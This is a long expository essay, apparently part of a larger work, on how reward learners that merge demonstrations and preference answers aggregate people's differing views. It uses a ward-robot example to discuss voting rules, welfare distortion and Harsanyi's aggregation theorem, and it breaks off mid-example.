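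Some methods set the balance between the two kinds of data by hand. AIHF's objective does so with a constant c, which multiplies the average fit to the demonstrations. If we apply that objective to the ward and count each of the nurses' choices as one item, c determines how much each nurse counts relative to each patient. With c = 1, the 20 nurses as a group count as much as the 500 patients, so each nurse counts as much as 25 patients and θ* is 0. Setting c = 2 returns θ* to +0.33. To count every person equally, the hospital would need c = 0.04, and an engineer tuning c for a good benchmark score would have no reason to try that value. The weighting can also be less visible, as in a method by Mehta and Losey, mentioned by Baur and colleagues, that adds together losses for demonstrations, corrections and preferences. There, design choices such as sampling rates determine how much influence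 each has.

Baur and colleagues object that hand-set weights are arbitrary, since it is unclear how to weight, for example, one demonstration against 25 preferences. MAVRL has no such weights. This is clearly an improvement when everyone shares a reward, because Bayes' rule then weighs each observation by how much it reveals about that reward. But when people disagree, it gives more influence to those whose data is more informative. One nurse could then outweigh fifty patients without anyone having to choose or defend that weighting.

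The training objective can shift the balance again. Bayes' rule adds up the log-probabilities of all the data, but the objective that Baur and colleagues print averages within each type of feedback before adding the types together. Taken literally, it would weigh one average run, which contains 50 choices, against one average answer. On the ward, θ* would then be about +0.96, and recruiting a thousand more patients with the same preferences wouldn't change it.

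MAVRL's robustness tests suggest that one type of feedback can influence the learned reward much more than the others. On the grid tasks, the learner had one demonstration, 64 preferences, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Corrupting only the ratings left its score at 100 on both the cliff grid and the sparse grid, and corrupting only the stops left it at 100 and 90. Corrupting all four types lowered the scores to 43 and 50, and corrupting only the demonstration lowered them about as much. The corruptions differed in size, so these results don't measure influence cleanly. Still, corrupting one demonstration that the learner treated as nearly perfect did more damage than corrupting hundreds of other signals. A demonstration from a nurse with different aims, instead of from a noisy simulation, would probably have as much influence.

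### What each kind of data can settle

So far the nurses and patients have disagreed about a single number. A real reward function has many such numbers, called weights, and demonstrations and comparisons differ in which ones they determine. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves. It assumes an expert who makes no mistakes, so each piece of feedback rules out every list of weights that contradicts it. The ambiguity is the volume of the region of weights that have not been ruled out.

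With unlimited data, comparisons provably leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. A demonstration shows only that the expert's run is at least as good as any other run from the same starting point. Comparisons can show this too, but they can also rank two runs that the expert would never choose, or two runs that start in different places. The proof requires that at least one such ranking doesn't already follow from the demonstrations, which is usually true.

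With little data, the order reverses. In a small simulated grid with two reward features, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of each type, 100 times for each amount. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards at every amount. A single demonstration already cut the region to a sliver, because every step compares the expert's action with the alternatives. Each comparison supplies only one constraint, and comparisons came close to demonstrations only when there were about 15 to 20 of each.

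This is the ward calculation in a different form, since each demonstration contributes many choices and each answer contributes one. A pilot study with a handful of runs and answers is likely to produce a reward that favours whoever steered the robot. The theorem about unlimited data is harder to apply here because it assumes one true reward. If nurses and patients flatly contradict each other and neither makes mistakes, there may be no useful weights left. But the theorem does suggest that a merged reward might follow each group on questions where only that group has given evidence. The nurses' runs show which run is best, and the patients' answers may be the only evidence about how to rank the rest. When a trolley blocks the corridor and the robot has to take its second choice, it may switch from the nurses' priorities to the patients'.

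### Compromises that nobody wants

A merged reward that falls between the two groups' positions is not always a fair compromise. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) gave an early example in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. One annotator loves iced coffee and another loves hot coffee. For each question, the experimenter picks one of them at random, serves two cups at random temperatures and records which cup the annotator prefers, but not who answered. In the simulation, 40% of the answers came from the annotator who likes iced coffee. A model trained on the answers as if they came from one person learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys.

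Lukewarm coffee does well because it rarely loses a comparison by a wide margin. The iced-coffee drinker chooses it over hot coffee, the hot-coffee drinker chooses it over iced coffee, and both choose it over coffee that is scalding or nearly frozen. A Bradley–Terry fit gives high reward to whatever wins often against the available rivals, so it is related to the Borda rule, which the next section covers. The answers also barely reflect how much either annotator dislikes lukewarm coffee. Once someone is almost certain to choose iced over lukewarm, disliking lukewarm coffee even more changes almost none of their answers.

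Whether to split the difference therefore depends on how much people value the middle option. In the example with three runs, the medium run earned 3 from both the nurse and the patient, whose favourites each earned 4, so both would probably accept it. In the coffee example, the middle option is nearly worthless to both sides.

The same thing happened with a language model. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator who preferred short sentences, of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and another who preferred long ones, of 30 to 50. They mixed the two annotators' answers to 32,768 pairs of sentences. The model trained on the mixture wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either annotator's taste would. They also simulated a single annotator who liked short and long sentences but not medium ones, and the model trained on that annotator's answers learned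 to write both short and long sentences. So the reward model could represent a preference for two separate lengths, and the problem came from treating two people's answers as one person's.

A merged reward can even give weight to a feature that neither group cares about. In another invented case, the robot has a warning lamp, and nobody minds whether it is bright or dim. Nurses and patients each make 1,000 choices, with θ again +1 and −1 and d = 0.5. When the nurses choose, the faster option has the brighter lamp half the time. In the patients' recordings, the faster run has the brighter lamp 95% of the time, perhaps because someone filmed the fast runs in the evening.

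The learner has no information about who made each choice. People pick the faster run 46% of the time when it is the brighter one and 60% of the time when it is the dimmer one. The first figure comes mostly from patients and the second mostly from nurses, but a learner with one reward function can only fit the difference by giving weight to the lamp's brightness. If brightness also differs by 0.5 in each pair, the fit gives speed a weight of +0.25 and brightness a weight of −0.56. The robot will dim its warning lamp, and will give up speed to do so, although none of the nurses or patients care how bright the lamp is.

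Wojtowicz and colleagues took choices between language-model responses by 2,387 human annotators, estimated each annotator's preferences separately, and calculated how each would fare under a single model fitted to everyone's answers. Some would have been worse off than if the model had picked between responses at random. The same happened with a model designed to maximise the annotators' total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues could limit or prevent such losses by setting a minimum level of welfare for every annotator, but average welfare fell further as they raised the minimum. The pooled model has no such minimum and isn't fitted to maximise welfare. Fitting it makes its errors cancel, regardless of how good or bad the result is for anybody.

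More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only brings the estimate closer to θ*. With the ward's 1,500 choices, the standard error of θ is about 0.10. With 150,000 choices in the same proportions, it would be about 0.01, and the learner would be practically certain of a value near +0.33, having ruled out the correct values for every nurse (+1) and every patient (−1).

Recruiting only patients, by contrast, changes the proportions and so moves the limit. With 1,000 patients, θ* would be exactly zero, and with any more the robot would favor the patients over the nurses. If the nurses chose with β = 2 and the learner knew it, the hospital would need about 3,800 patients to outweigh the same twenty nurses.

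## Do demonstrations and preference answers count people's views by the same rule?

Twenty nurses outweighed five hundred patients because the nurses made more choices. Randomly assigning everyone on the ward to steer or to answer would remove that advantage, since both groups would then be the same mixture of people. Even then, the two kinds of data would often rank the runs differently, and not just by chance. This is because fitting a reward function to the choices of people who differ works like counting votes, and the usual models count demonstrations and preference answers by different voting rules.

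The plurality rule ranks options by how many people put them first. The Borda rule ranks them by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative.

### Preference answers and the Borda rule

Suppose the robot drives a single corridor, each run has a reward of its own that no formula ties to the others, and answerers compare every pair of runs equally often. Let P(x, y) be the share of answers that favour run x over run y. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry fit chooses the rewards that maximise

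Σ P(x, y) log σ(r_x − r_y),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different runs. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each reward is zero, so for every run x

Σ_y P(x, y) = Σ_y σ(r_x − r_y).

This is the cancellation of errors from the previous section, with one equation for each run. Dividing the left side by the number of rivals gives x's Borda score. Adding ½ to the right side, for a comparison of x with itself (σ(0) = ½), gives f(r_x), where f(t) = Σ_z σ(t − r_z). The sum covers all the runs, so f is the same function for each of them. Since f increases with t, a run with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

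*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this proof and traces the result's history. The equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and so did Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had produced the results. Anderson and others dropped that assumption in 2009, and Siththaranjan and others restated the theorem for language models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces their version.

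### Demonstrations and the plurality rule

The corresponding result for demonstrations takes even less work. Let s_x be the share of demonstrations that show run x, and let p_x, which is proportional to exp(r_x), be that run's softmax probability. The fit maximises Σ s_x log p_x, and its slope with respect to r_x is s_x − p_x. At the maximum, then, p_x = s_x, which means that

r_x = log s_x + constant.

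The fitted reward therefore ranks runs by how often people demonstrate them. If everyone demonstrates their favourite, this is the plurality rule, and a person's second and third choices have no effect. If everybody on the ward ranked the same run second, nobody would demonstrate it, and its fitted reward would fall without limit.

### One ward, two rankings

Let A be a fast run, B a medium one and C a slow one. On the ward, 40% of people rank the runs A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them C, B, A, and 25% rank them B, A, C. Everyone follows their own ranking without error, whether steering or answering. Only differences in reward matter, so the table sets C's reward to zero in each fit.

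| Run | First choices | Average win rate | Reward from demonstrations | Reward from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | 40% | 52.5% | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| B (medium) | 25% | 62.5% | −0.34 | 0.76 |
| C (slow) | 35% | 35% | 0 | 0 |

The fast run ranks first in the demonstrations and the medium run last, while in the answers the medium run ranks first and the slow run last. The same people produced both rankings, with the same opinions and no mistakes. The difference comes from the 75% who rank the medium run second. They never demonstrate it, but they choose it whenever the other run on the screen is their least favourite. A hospital that saw these two rankings might easily, and wrongly, conclude that its steerers and answerers wanted different things.

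The result is exact under the four conditions I have used so far: there is a single situation (for a language model, a single prompt), each option's reward can be set independently, the answers cover every pair of options, and first choices are made without noise. Most real data sets meet none of these conditions.

### What a hybrid does with the two rules

Suppose a hybrid reward learner has n_D demonstrations and n_P answers, with the answers spread evenly over the three pairs. Setting the slope of the combined log-likelihood to zero gives

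n_D s_x + (n_P/3) Σ_y P(x, y) = n_D p_x + (n_P/3) Σ_y σ(r_x − r_y).

The right side is again larger for the run with the higher reward, so the hybrid ranks the runs by the left side, a weighted sum of their plurality and Borda scores. Each person's first choice gets n_D + 2n_P/3 points, their second gets n_P/3 and their third gets none. A second-place vote therefore counts for n_P / (3n_D + 2n_P) of a first-place vote. This fraction is 0 with demonstrations alone and ½ with preference answers alone.

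With equal numbers of demonstrations and answers, a second place is worth a fifth of a first place. The fitted rewards are then about 0.29 for A, 0.15 for B and 0 for C, so the robot drives fast. A and B tie at 2.25 answers per demonstration, when a second place is worth 0.3 of a first place. With more answers, the robot switches to the medium run. If the learner assumes different consistency parameters for the two kinds of data, each count is multiplied by its β, so trusting the demonstrations more moves the result towards plurality. This effect adds to the weighting by information described earlier, and it occurs even when no group has more influence than another.

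Training in stages also mixes the rules. Li and colleagues showed in a simple case that a staged system behaves as if its reward were R_D + R_P. On this ward, the sum is 0.62 for A (fast), 0.42 for B (medium) and 0 for C (slow), so the robot would drive fast 42% of the time, at medium pace 35% and slowly 23%.

### Noise, near-copies and majority labels

Noise brings the two rules closer together. Suppose each person's rewards are 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, and people demonstrate with consistency β instead of always showing their favourite. They then sometimes demonstrate their second choice, and a second place is worth 1 / (1 + e^β) of a first place. At β = 1 this is 0.27, and the demonstrations still put the fast run first. Below about β = 0.85 it exceeds 0.3, and the demonstrations put the medium run first, as the answers do at every noise level in this example.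 The two sources therefore conflict most when people are consistent, which is also when each source looks most trustworthy.

Near-copies of an option affect demonstrations and preference answers differently. If the robot has two almost identical fast runs, the 40% who like driving fast may split evenly between them. Each then gets 20% of the demonstrations, and the slow run wins with 35%. Preference answers don't split this way, but copies can still shrink one run's lead over another. Ten copies of the slow run among the recordings would cut the medium run's lead over the fast run from 0.28 to about 0.07, because most comparisons would then be against slow runs, which the medium and fast runs beat equally often.

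Copies can also reverse a Borda ranking. Suppose 55% of people prefer a fast run to a slow one. The hospital then adds a second slow run with a slightly squeaky wheel, which everyone likes a little less than the first. The fast run still wins 55% of its comparisons, but the original slow run now wins 45% against the fast run and 100% against its squeaky copy. Its average of 72.5% puts it in first place, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options in crowded regions, so that a group of near-copies counts roughly as one option. The result still depends on how someone chooses to measure closeness.

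Many developers collect several answers to each question and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting Bradley–Terry to these labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. In the squeaky-wheel case, the fast run beats both slow runs and returns to first place. With runs A, B and C, Copeland agrees with Borda in putting B first, because B beats A 60% to 40% and C 65% to 35%. So how the hospital cleans its labels can change the voting rule.

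### Rewards built from features

A learner that has to score runs it has never seen can't fit a separate reward to each one, so it calculates rewards from features, and then neither theorem need hold. The ward robot's original formula, w × speed + (1 − w) × quiet, gives the medium run a reward of 3 for any w. Fitting w to the demonstrations above, with β = 1, gives about 0.52, so the fast run earns 2.6 and the slow run 2.4. The medium run comes first although the fewest people demonstrated it. Fitting w to the answers gives about 0.55 and the same ranking. The two sources agree only because no w between 0 and 1 can put the medium run last, which is where the demonstrations would otherwise put it.

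With a different formula, the medium run might never rank first. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, consider three options at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A reward proportional to position can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and the middle option ranks second in both. If the robot's reward were proportional to speed alone, no data could make it rank a medium pace first.

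Richer features are only a partial solution. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from features too coarse to tell options apart, and it shrinks as the features get richer. The second comes from majority cycles like the one among Zeng and colleagues' three patients. It tends to grow with richer features, because distinguishing more options also introduces more comparisons that no single reward can fit. In experiments with synthetic data and three real preference data sets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

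Features can even make a reward model contradict everyone. An unrestricted Borda ranking never does this: if all the answerers prefer one run to another, the first gets the higher reward. Economists call this property Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that it can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of features, for Bradley–Terry and for a wide class of other training losses. Their proof uses six options, but four are enough, as in this ward version:

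| Run | Speed | Smoothness | Reward for 60% of people | Reward for 40% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.005 | 4.005 | −0.99 |

The majority's reward is speed plus three times smoothness, and the minority simply dislikes speed. Everybody prefers run 4 to run 3. If people answer without error and compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives speed a weight of about 0.19 and smoothness about 0.13, so run 3 gets a slightly higher reward than run 4. The fit has only two weights to adjust, and they depend mostly on the comparisons between runs that differ a lot. Runs 3 and 4 are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit.

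The mistake in this example would also do the ward almost no harm, and the theorem doesn't establish how often larger ones occur. But it does rule out a guarantee one might have assumed. Ge and colleagues show that the same models can also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the learned ranking to be the majority's if some reward function of the permitted kind agrees with the majority on every pair. Using only majority labels restores this second property, but every linear rule that relies on those labels alone violates the first. Their own rule satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing at each step the option with the best Copeland score that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

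Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They could restore it for linear rewards by choosing comparisons that point equally often in every direction, between options that are always the same distance apart. Even then, the learned ranking could contradict the majority's.

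Nasipuri and colleagues instead take the data as given and start from a linear reward. They add a separate adjustment to each option's reward and find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies both properties, ignoring the majority requirement if majorities form a cycle. The adjustments exist only for options in the data, so a robot choosing a new run would have to rely on the linear part. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a data set of real people's judgments, this version reduced violations of the two properties by about 16% compared with an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

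### How much welfare pooled answers can lose

A ranking can satisfy both properties and still serve people badly, because it ignores how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and assume that people answer by Bradley–Terry with a common β. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that anyone could have achieved, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. (Averaging assumes that one person's utility is comparable with another's, which is a large assumption.)

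Suppose the robot has eleven runs, one of which is nearly silent. For 20% of patients, the silent run has utility 1 and the others have 0. For the remaining 80%, the silent run has utility 0 and the others have 0.1 each. With β = 5, patients in the first group almost always choose the silent run when comparing it with another, while those in the second group choose the other run 62% of the time. Overall, the silent run wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other run. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but a learner that gets only one answer from each patient cannot identify it, however many patients take part.

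Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove that no method with one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This lower bound is 1.08 at β = 1 and about 2.5 at β = 5. The Borda rule's distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 1.17 and 6.4 for these values of β, and is at least roughly β when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward function at all, achieves the lower bound. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends that guarantee to overlapping groups of users. It explains that a high β is harmful because, as people become more consistent, their answers reveal the order of their preferences more reliably but less about the strength. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about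 who gave which answer, no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from pooled comparisons.

Demonstrations do better in the silent-run example. If the 80% spread their demonstrations evenly over the other ten runs, each of those gets 8%, and the silent run comes first with 20%. But this depends on the number of alternatives. With only three other runs, each would get about 27%, and the silent run would come last. Gölz and colleagues mention another case, due to Caragiannis and Procaccia. If each person votes for a single option with probability equal to its utility to them, and each person's utilities add up to 1, then an option's expected number of votes equals its total utility. Softmax demonstrators don't choose quite this way, but the case shows that a count of single choices can contain information about strength of preference that pairwise answers lose.

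The losses can be much larger when training also keeps a system close to a starting policy, as it usually does for language models. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where the distortion grows exponentially with β. On the ward, such a case would be one where nearly all the recordings involve a run that the robot's starting policy almost never drives. The fit concentrates on that run and puts the others in the wrong order, but the robot can realistically choose only among those others.

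Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that this exponential result comes from a mismatch between the recordings and the starting policy. When the two match and learned rewards are clipped to a limited range, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A summary of the paper for general readers concludes that the standard method "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences". This seems a fair correction, but it leaves the lower bound in place, and a hospital that films whichever runs are convenient has no particular reason to expect its recordings to match the starting policy.

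### The case for broad acceptability

A hospital might care about more than average utility. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda rule rewards widely acceptable options and penalizes divisive ones. On the ward with runs A, B and C, nobody ranks the medium run last, while 35% rank the fast run last and 65% the slow one. The robot passes everyone's door, so there is a good argument for the medium run, even if only a quarter of the ward would have chosen it.

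Critics usually object that such a rule favours bland options over distinctive ones, as with the lukewarm coffee in Dumoulin and colleagues' simulation. We can't tell from people's rankings whether the medium run is another such case. The squeaky-wheel example is another reason for caution, because its Borda winner would not have won without a copy that nobody wanted.

I find the argument from broad acceptability fairly convincing for preference answers about a shared corridor, but it supports the Borda rule, not the hybrid. Each demonstration added to the data makes a second-place ranking count for less, which reduces the advantage of the run that most people would accept. A hospital that wants a broadly acceptable robot would do better to use demonstrations to teach it how to take a corner, and preference answers to set its pace.

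## Does Harsanyi's theorem justify adding people's rewards together?

Voting rules ignore how strong people's preferences are. Adding rewards together takes strength into account, and some of the methods already described come close to adding them. Training in stages behaves like R_D + R_P, and a joint fit to a single feature gives roughly a weighted average of the two groups' rewards. These sums were by-products of the fitting, and nobody defended them as fair. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers typically assume a system serving several people should maximise their aggregate preferences, and that they overlook how contested people's values are. The best-known argument for aggregating by addition is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons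 of Utility* (1955).

### From gambles to a sum

Harsanyi's theorem starts from choices among gambles, whereas Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem starts from rankings alone. For example, a nurse may get her supplies in 5, 10 or 15 minutes, where 5 minutes has a utility of 1 and 15 minutes has a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between waiting 10 minutes for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of 5 minutes and a 30% chance of 15, then 10 minutes has a utility of 0.7.

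John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such numbers exist for any person whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The first two are that she can compare any two gambles and that her comparisons never run in a circle. The third is that mixing the same chance of another outcome into two gambles doesn't change which she prefers. The fourth is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers some mix of A and C to B, and B to some other mix. A person who satisfies these axioms always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The zero and the unit of this von Neumann–Morgenstern utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we multiply all her utilities by 10 and add 3, they still describe the same preferences.

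Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three assumptions:

1. Every individual's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms.
2. Society's preferences satisfy them too, where "society" means whoever decides for the group (on the ward, the hospital).
3. If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that society's utility for an outcome x is

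W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

where uᵢ is individual i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and the weights wᵢ and the number c are constants. d’Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, point out that a weight can still be zero or even negative. To make all the weights positive, we need a stronger condition, strong Pareto: society must also prefer any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes.

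*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with two people dividing fruit, and the argument also applies to the ward. Here the nurse cares only about time, and an added patient cares only about noise. The robot can pass the patient's door silently (utility 1 for him), humming (0.4) or rattling (0). We set the hospital's scale so that 15 minutes with rattling is 0 and 5 minutes in silence is 1. We want to find x, the hospital's utility for 10 minutes with humming.

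In one coin toss, heads brings 10 minutes with humming and tails brings 15 minutes with rattling. In another, heads brings 10 minutes with rattling and tails brings 15 minutes with humming. Both tosses give the nurse an even chance of 10 or 15 minutes and the patient an even chance of humming or rattling. The nurse and the patient are therefore each indifferent between the tosses, and by Pareto indifference so is the hospital.

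Now let w be the hospital's utility for 5 minutes with rattling, which is the nurse's best outcome and the patient's worst. The nurse is indifferent between 10 minutes and her 70% gamble, and the patient doesn't mind either way, so the hospital must value 10 minutes with rattling at 0.7w. Similarly, if v is its utility for 15 minutes in silence, it must value 15 minutes with humming at 0.4v. The two coin tosses have the same expected utility, so

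½x + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.7w + ½ × 0.4v,

which gives x = 0.7w + 0.4v. Repeating the argument for 5 minutes in silence shows that w + v = 1.

The hospital has to add people's rewards because it averages over probabilities and because it is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's words, "the mathematics of probability imprints itself on moral evaluation". The argument doesn't rely on sympathy or equality.

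### The missing weights

The answer still contains w, which says how good it is to give the nurse everything she wants and the patient nothing. Suppose the robot can make only three runs tonight:

| Run | Hospital's utility | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, rattling | w | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 minutes, humming | 0.4 + 0.3w | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 15 minutes, silent | 1 − w | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

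Every column satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions, yet a different run ranks first in each. The theorem determines the form of the hospital's reward function but not how to weigh the nurse's gains against the patient's, which is what the two disagreed about.

Whether two people's weights are equal depends on the units used to measure their utilities. If we measure the nurse's utility from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, her weight falls to a tenth of what it was and no decision changes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that we can always choose units with the weights built in, so that W becomes a plain sum. A weight therefore means nothing without an interpersonal comparison, a claim that a gain to one person is larger or smaller than a gain to another. d'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, under which swapping two people's utility levels makes no difference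 to society. This axiom is reasonable only if a utility of 0.7 means the same for the nurse as for the patient, which their choices among gambles don't establish.

A hybrid reward learner produces weights, but Harsanyi's theorem does not justify choosing those weights over others. With twenty nurses and five hundred patients, θ* was +0.33 when every choice counted once and −0.92 when every person counted once. Both values are weighted averages of the nurses' +1 and the patients' −1, so both have Harsanyi's form, although one robot drives fast and the other slowly.

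Some merged rewards aren't the weighted sums that Harsanyi's theorem describes. In the warning-lamp example, everyone was indifferent between a bright lamp and a dim one, but the merged reward favoured the dim one, which violates Pareto indifference. A weighted sum of their rewards couldn't have depended on brightness, because none of their rewards did.

The weights must also stay the same across situations, as Pitis (2023) explains in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. A merged reward that matches the nurses' reward in an empty corridor and the patients' when a trolley is in the way also fails this test. Accepting Harsanyi's assumptions is therefore a reason to reject some joint fits, but it doesn't justify trusting the weights in the others.

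### An observer who could be anyone

Harsanyi had already sketched a different argument in 1953, and this one does supply weights. Imagine an observer who is about to become somebody on the ward, with that person's situation and preferences, and who has an equal chance of becoming anyone. Suppose her preferences among such gambles satisfy the axioms, and that when she imagines being a particular person she accepts that person's own preferences. Then, as Mongin and Pivato (2016) set out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, she ranks outcomes by the average utility,

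W = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n.

On our ward, the impartial observer would have a 1 in 26 chance of being a nurse. When every choice counts once, the joint fit is comparable to giving her a 2 in 3 chance, so a supporter of the impartial observer should object to that fit.

The observer has an equal chance of being each person, so she counts everyone equally. She still needs a common unit for comparing their utilities. She has to compare being a nurse in a hurry with being a patient who can't sleep, and she does this by imagining herself in both positions. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can do this fully, since some of what shapes another person's preferences may be inaccessible to the observer. They also review the worry that an observer who sets aside all her own preferences may not be anybody in particular, which would make it unclear whose judgment we are consulting. Because attitudes to risk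 vary from person to person, two equally impartial observers could arrive at different formulas.

The philosopher John Rawls rejected both the equal probabilities and the use of expected utility. He argued that people who didn't know their own position would choose whatever was best for the worst-off, a rule called maximin. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. If one Markovian reward function ranks all of a robot's possible policies according to some combination of several others, that combination must be a weighted sum. A hospital that agreed with Rawls would therefore have trouble teaching maximin to a robot through a Markovian reward.

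Maximin isn't a weighted sum, unless the same group does worse under every policy. The rule of maximising the nurses' reward once the patients' reward has reached a certain minimum isn't one either. Under maximin, the right action now may depend on which group has done better so far, and a Markovian reward can't depend on that history. A hospital that knew exactly which policy it wanted could usually write a reward function that makes that policy optimal. But in a complicated task the robot probably won't find the optimal policy, so the reward function must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

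### Whether the sum measures well-being

Harsanyi adds up utilities, which are numbers derived from people's preferences between gambles. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he never showed that these numbers measure well-being, which is what utilitarians want to add up. The nurse's utility of 0.7 for a 10-minute wait may mean that 10 minutes is nearly as good for her as 5, or only that she dislikes taking risks.

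Suppose her well-being is the square of her utility, so that a 10-minute wait gives her 0.49. Both scales put the three waiting times in the same order, but cutting the wait from 15 minutes to 10 is 70% of the possible improvement in utility and about half of the possible improvement in well-being. If the same is true of the patient, a hospital that adds up utilities is adding up square roots of well-being, which gives more weight to gains for people with less well-being. Some people defend that view, called prioritarianism, as an alternative to utilitarianism.

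Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that Harsanyi can have missed the right quantity only if "well-being" already referred to a definite one. Greaves argues that before decision theory it probably didn't. People could say which of two lives was better for the person living it, but their usage didn't settle how much better. Similarly, everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume until somebody picks a meaning. Harsanyi picked a meaning for well-being, and his theorems show that, given his assumptions, overall good is a weighted sum of well-being in that sense.

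Greaves finds few alternatives that don't build on the utility scale. One could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measure whatever in the brain produces happiness, but there is no particular reason to think either number would match how much a change matters to the person. This is a good reply, though Greaves offers it tentatively and it covers only comparisons within one person's life. She accepts the separate objection that Harsanyi established a weighted sum but not equal weights.

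Her reply helps a hybrid reward learner less. She favours the utility scale because it comes from people's rankings of gambles, which reflect how much each outcome matters to them. A Bradley–Terry fit takes its scale from how consistently people choose between two certain outcomes. A patient might always pick the slightly quieter of two otherwise identical runs, even if he would hardly notice the difference at night. The fit would then assign the two runs very different rewards. A robot that maximises expected reward uses those numbers to decide which risks to take on his behalf. Harsanyi's theorem applies to them only if they also predict how he would choose among gambles, which the hospital could check by offering him a few.

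### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the assumption that society should maximise expected utility. Segal's *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* gives a numerical version of Diamond's example. Two people need a kidney, but only one kidney is available. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. The total is 1 whoever gets it, and the expected total from tossing a coin is also 1. With equal weights, Harsanyi's society must therefore be indifferent between giving the kidney to the first person, giving it to the second, and tossing a coin. But many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

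A milder version of this problem arises in the ward. Each night the robot must pass one of two doors, and it wakes the patient behind the door it passes. If being woken lowers both patients' rewards equally, the summed reward is the same whether the robot alternates between them or wakes the same one every night. If one patient loses 1% more reward than the other, a robot that maximises the sum will wake the patient who loses less every night.

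A defender of the theorem can reply that fairness is part of the outcome, because losing a fair draw is better than never having had a chance. The coin toss is then more than a mixture of the other two policies. This saves the axioms, but it makes the patients' utilities depend on how the robot chose the door as well as which door it passed. A recording of a single run doesn't show how the robot chose, so preference answers about recordings can't reveal how much the patients value fairness. One can instead drop the expected-utility axioms for society and let it strictly prefer the coin toss, but then society's utility is no longer a weighted sum of the patients' utilities.

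### When people believe different things

Both coin tosses in the proof were fair, and the nurse and the patient both knew it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe what can happen when people disagree about the probabilities. Two gentlemen may fight a duel, and either can back down. For each of them winning has a utility of 1, no duel has 0 and losing has −5. Each believes that he has an 85% chance of winning, so his expected utility from fighting is

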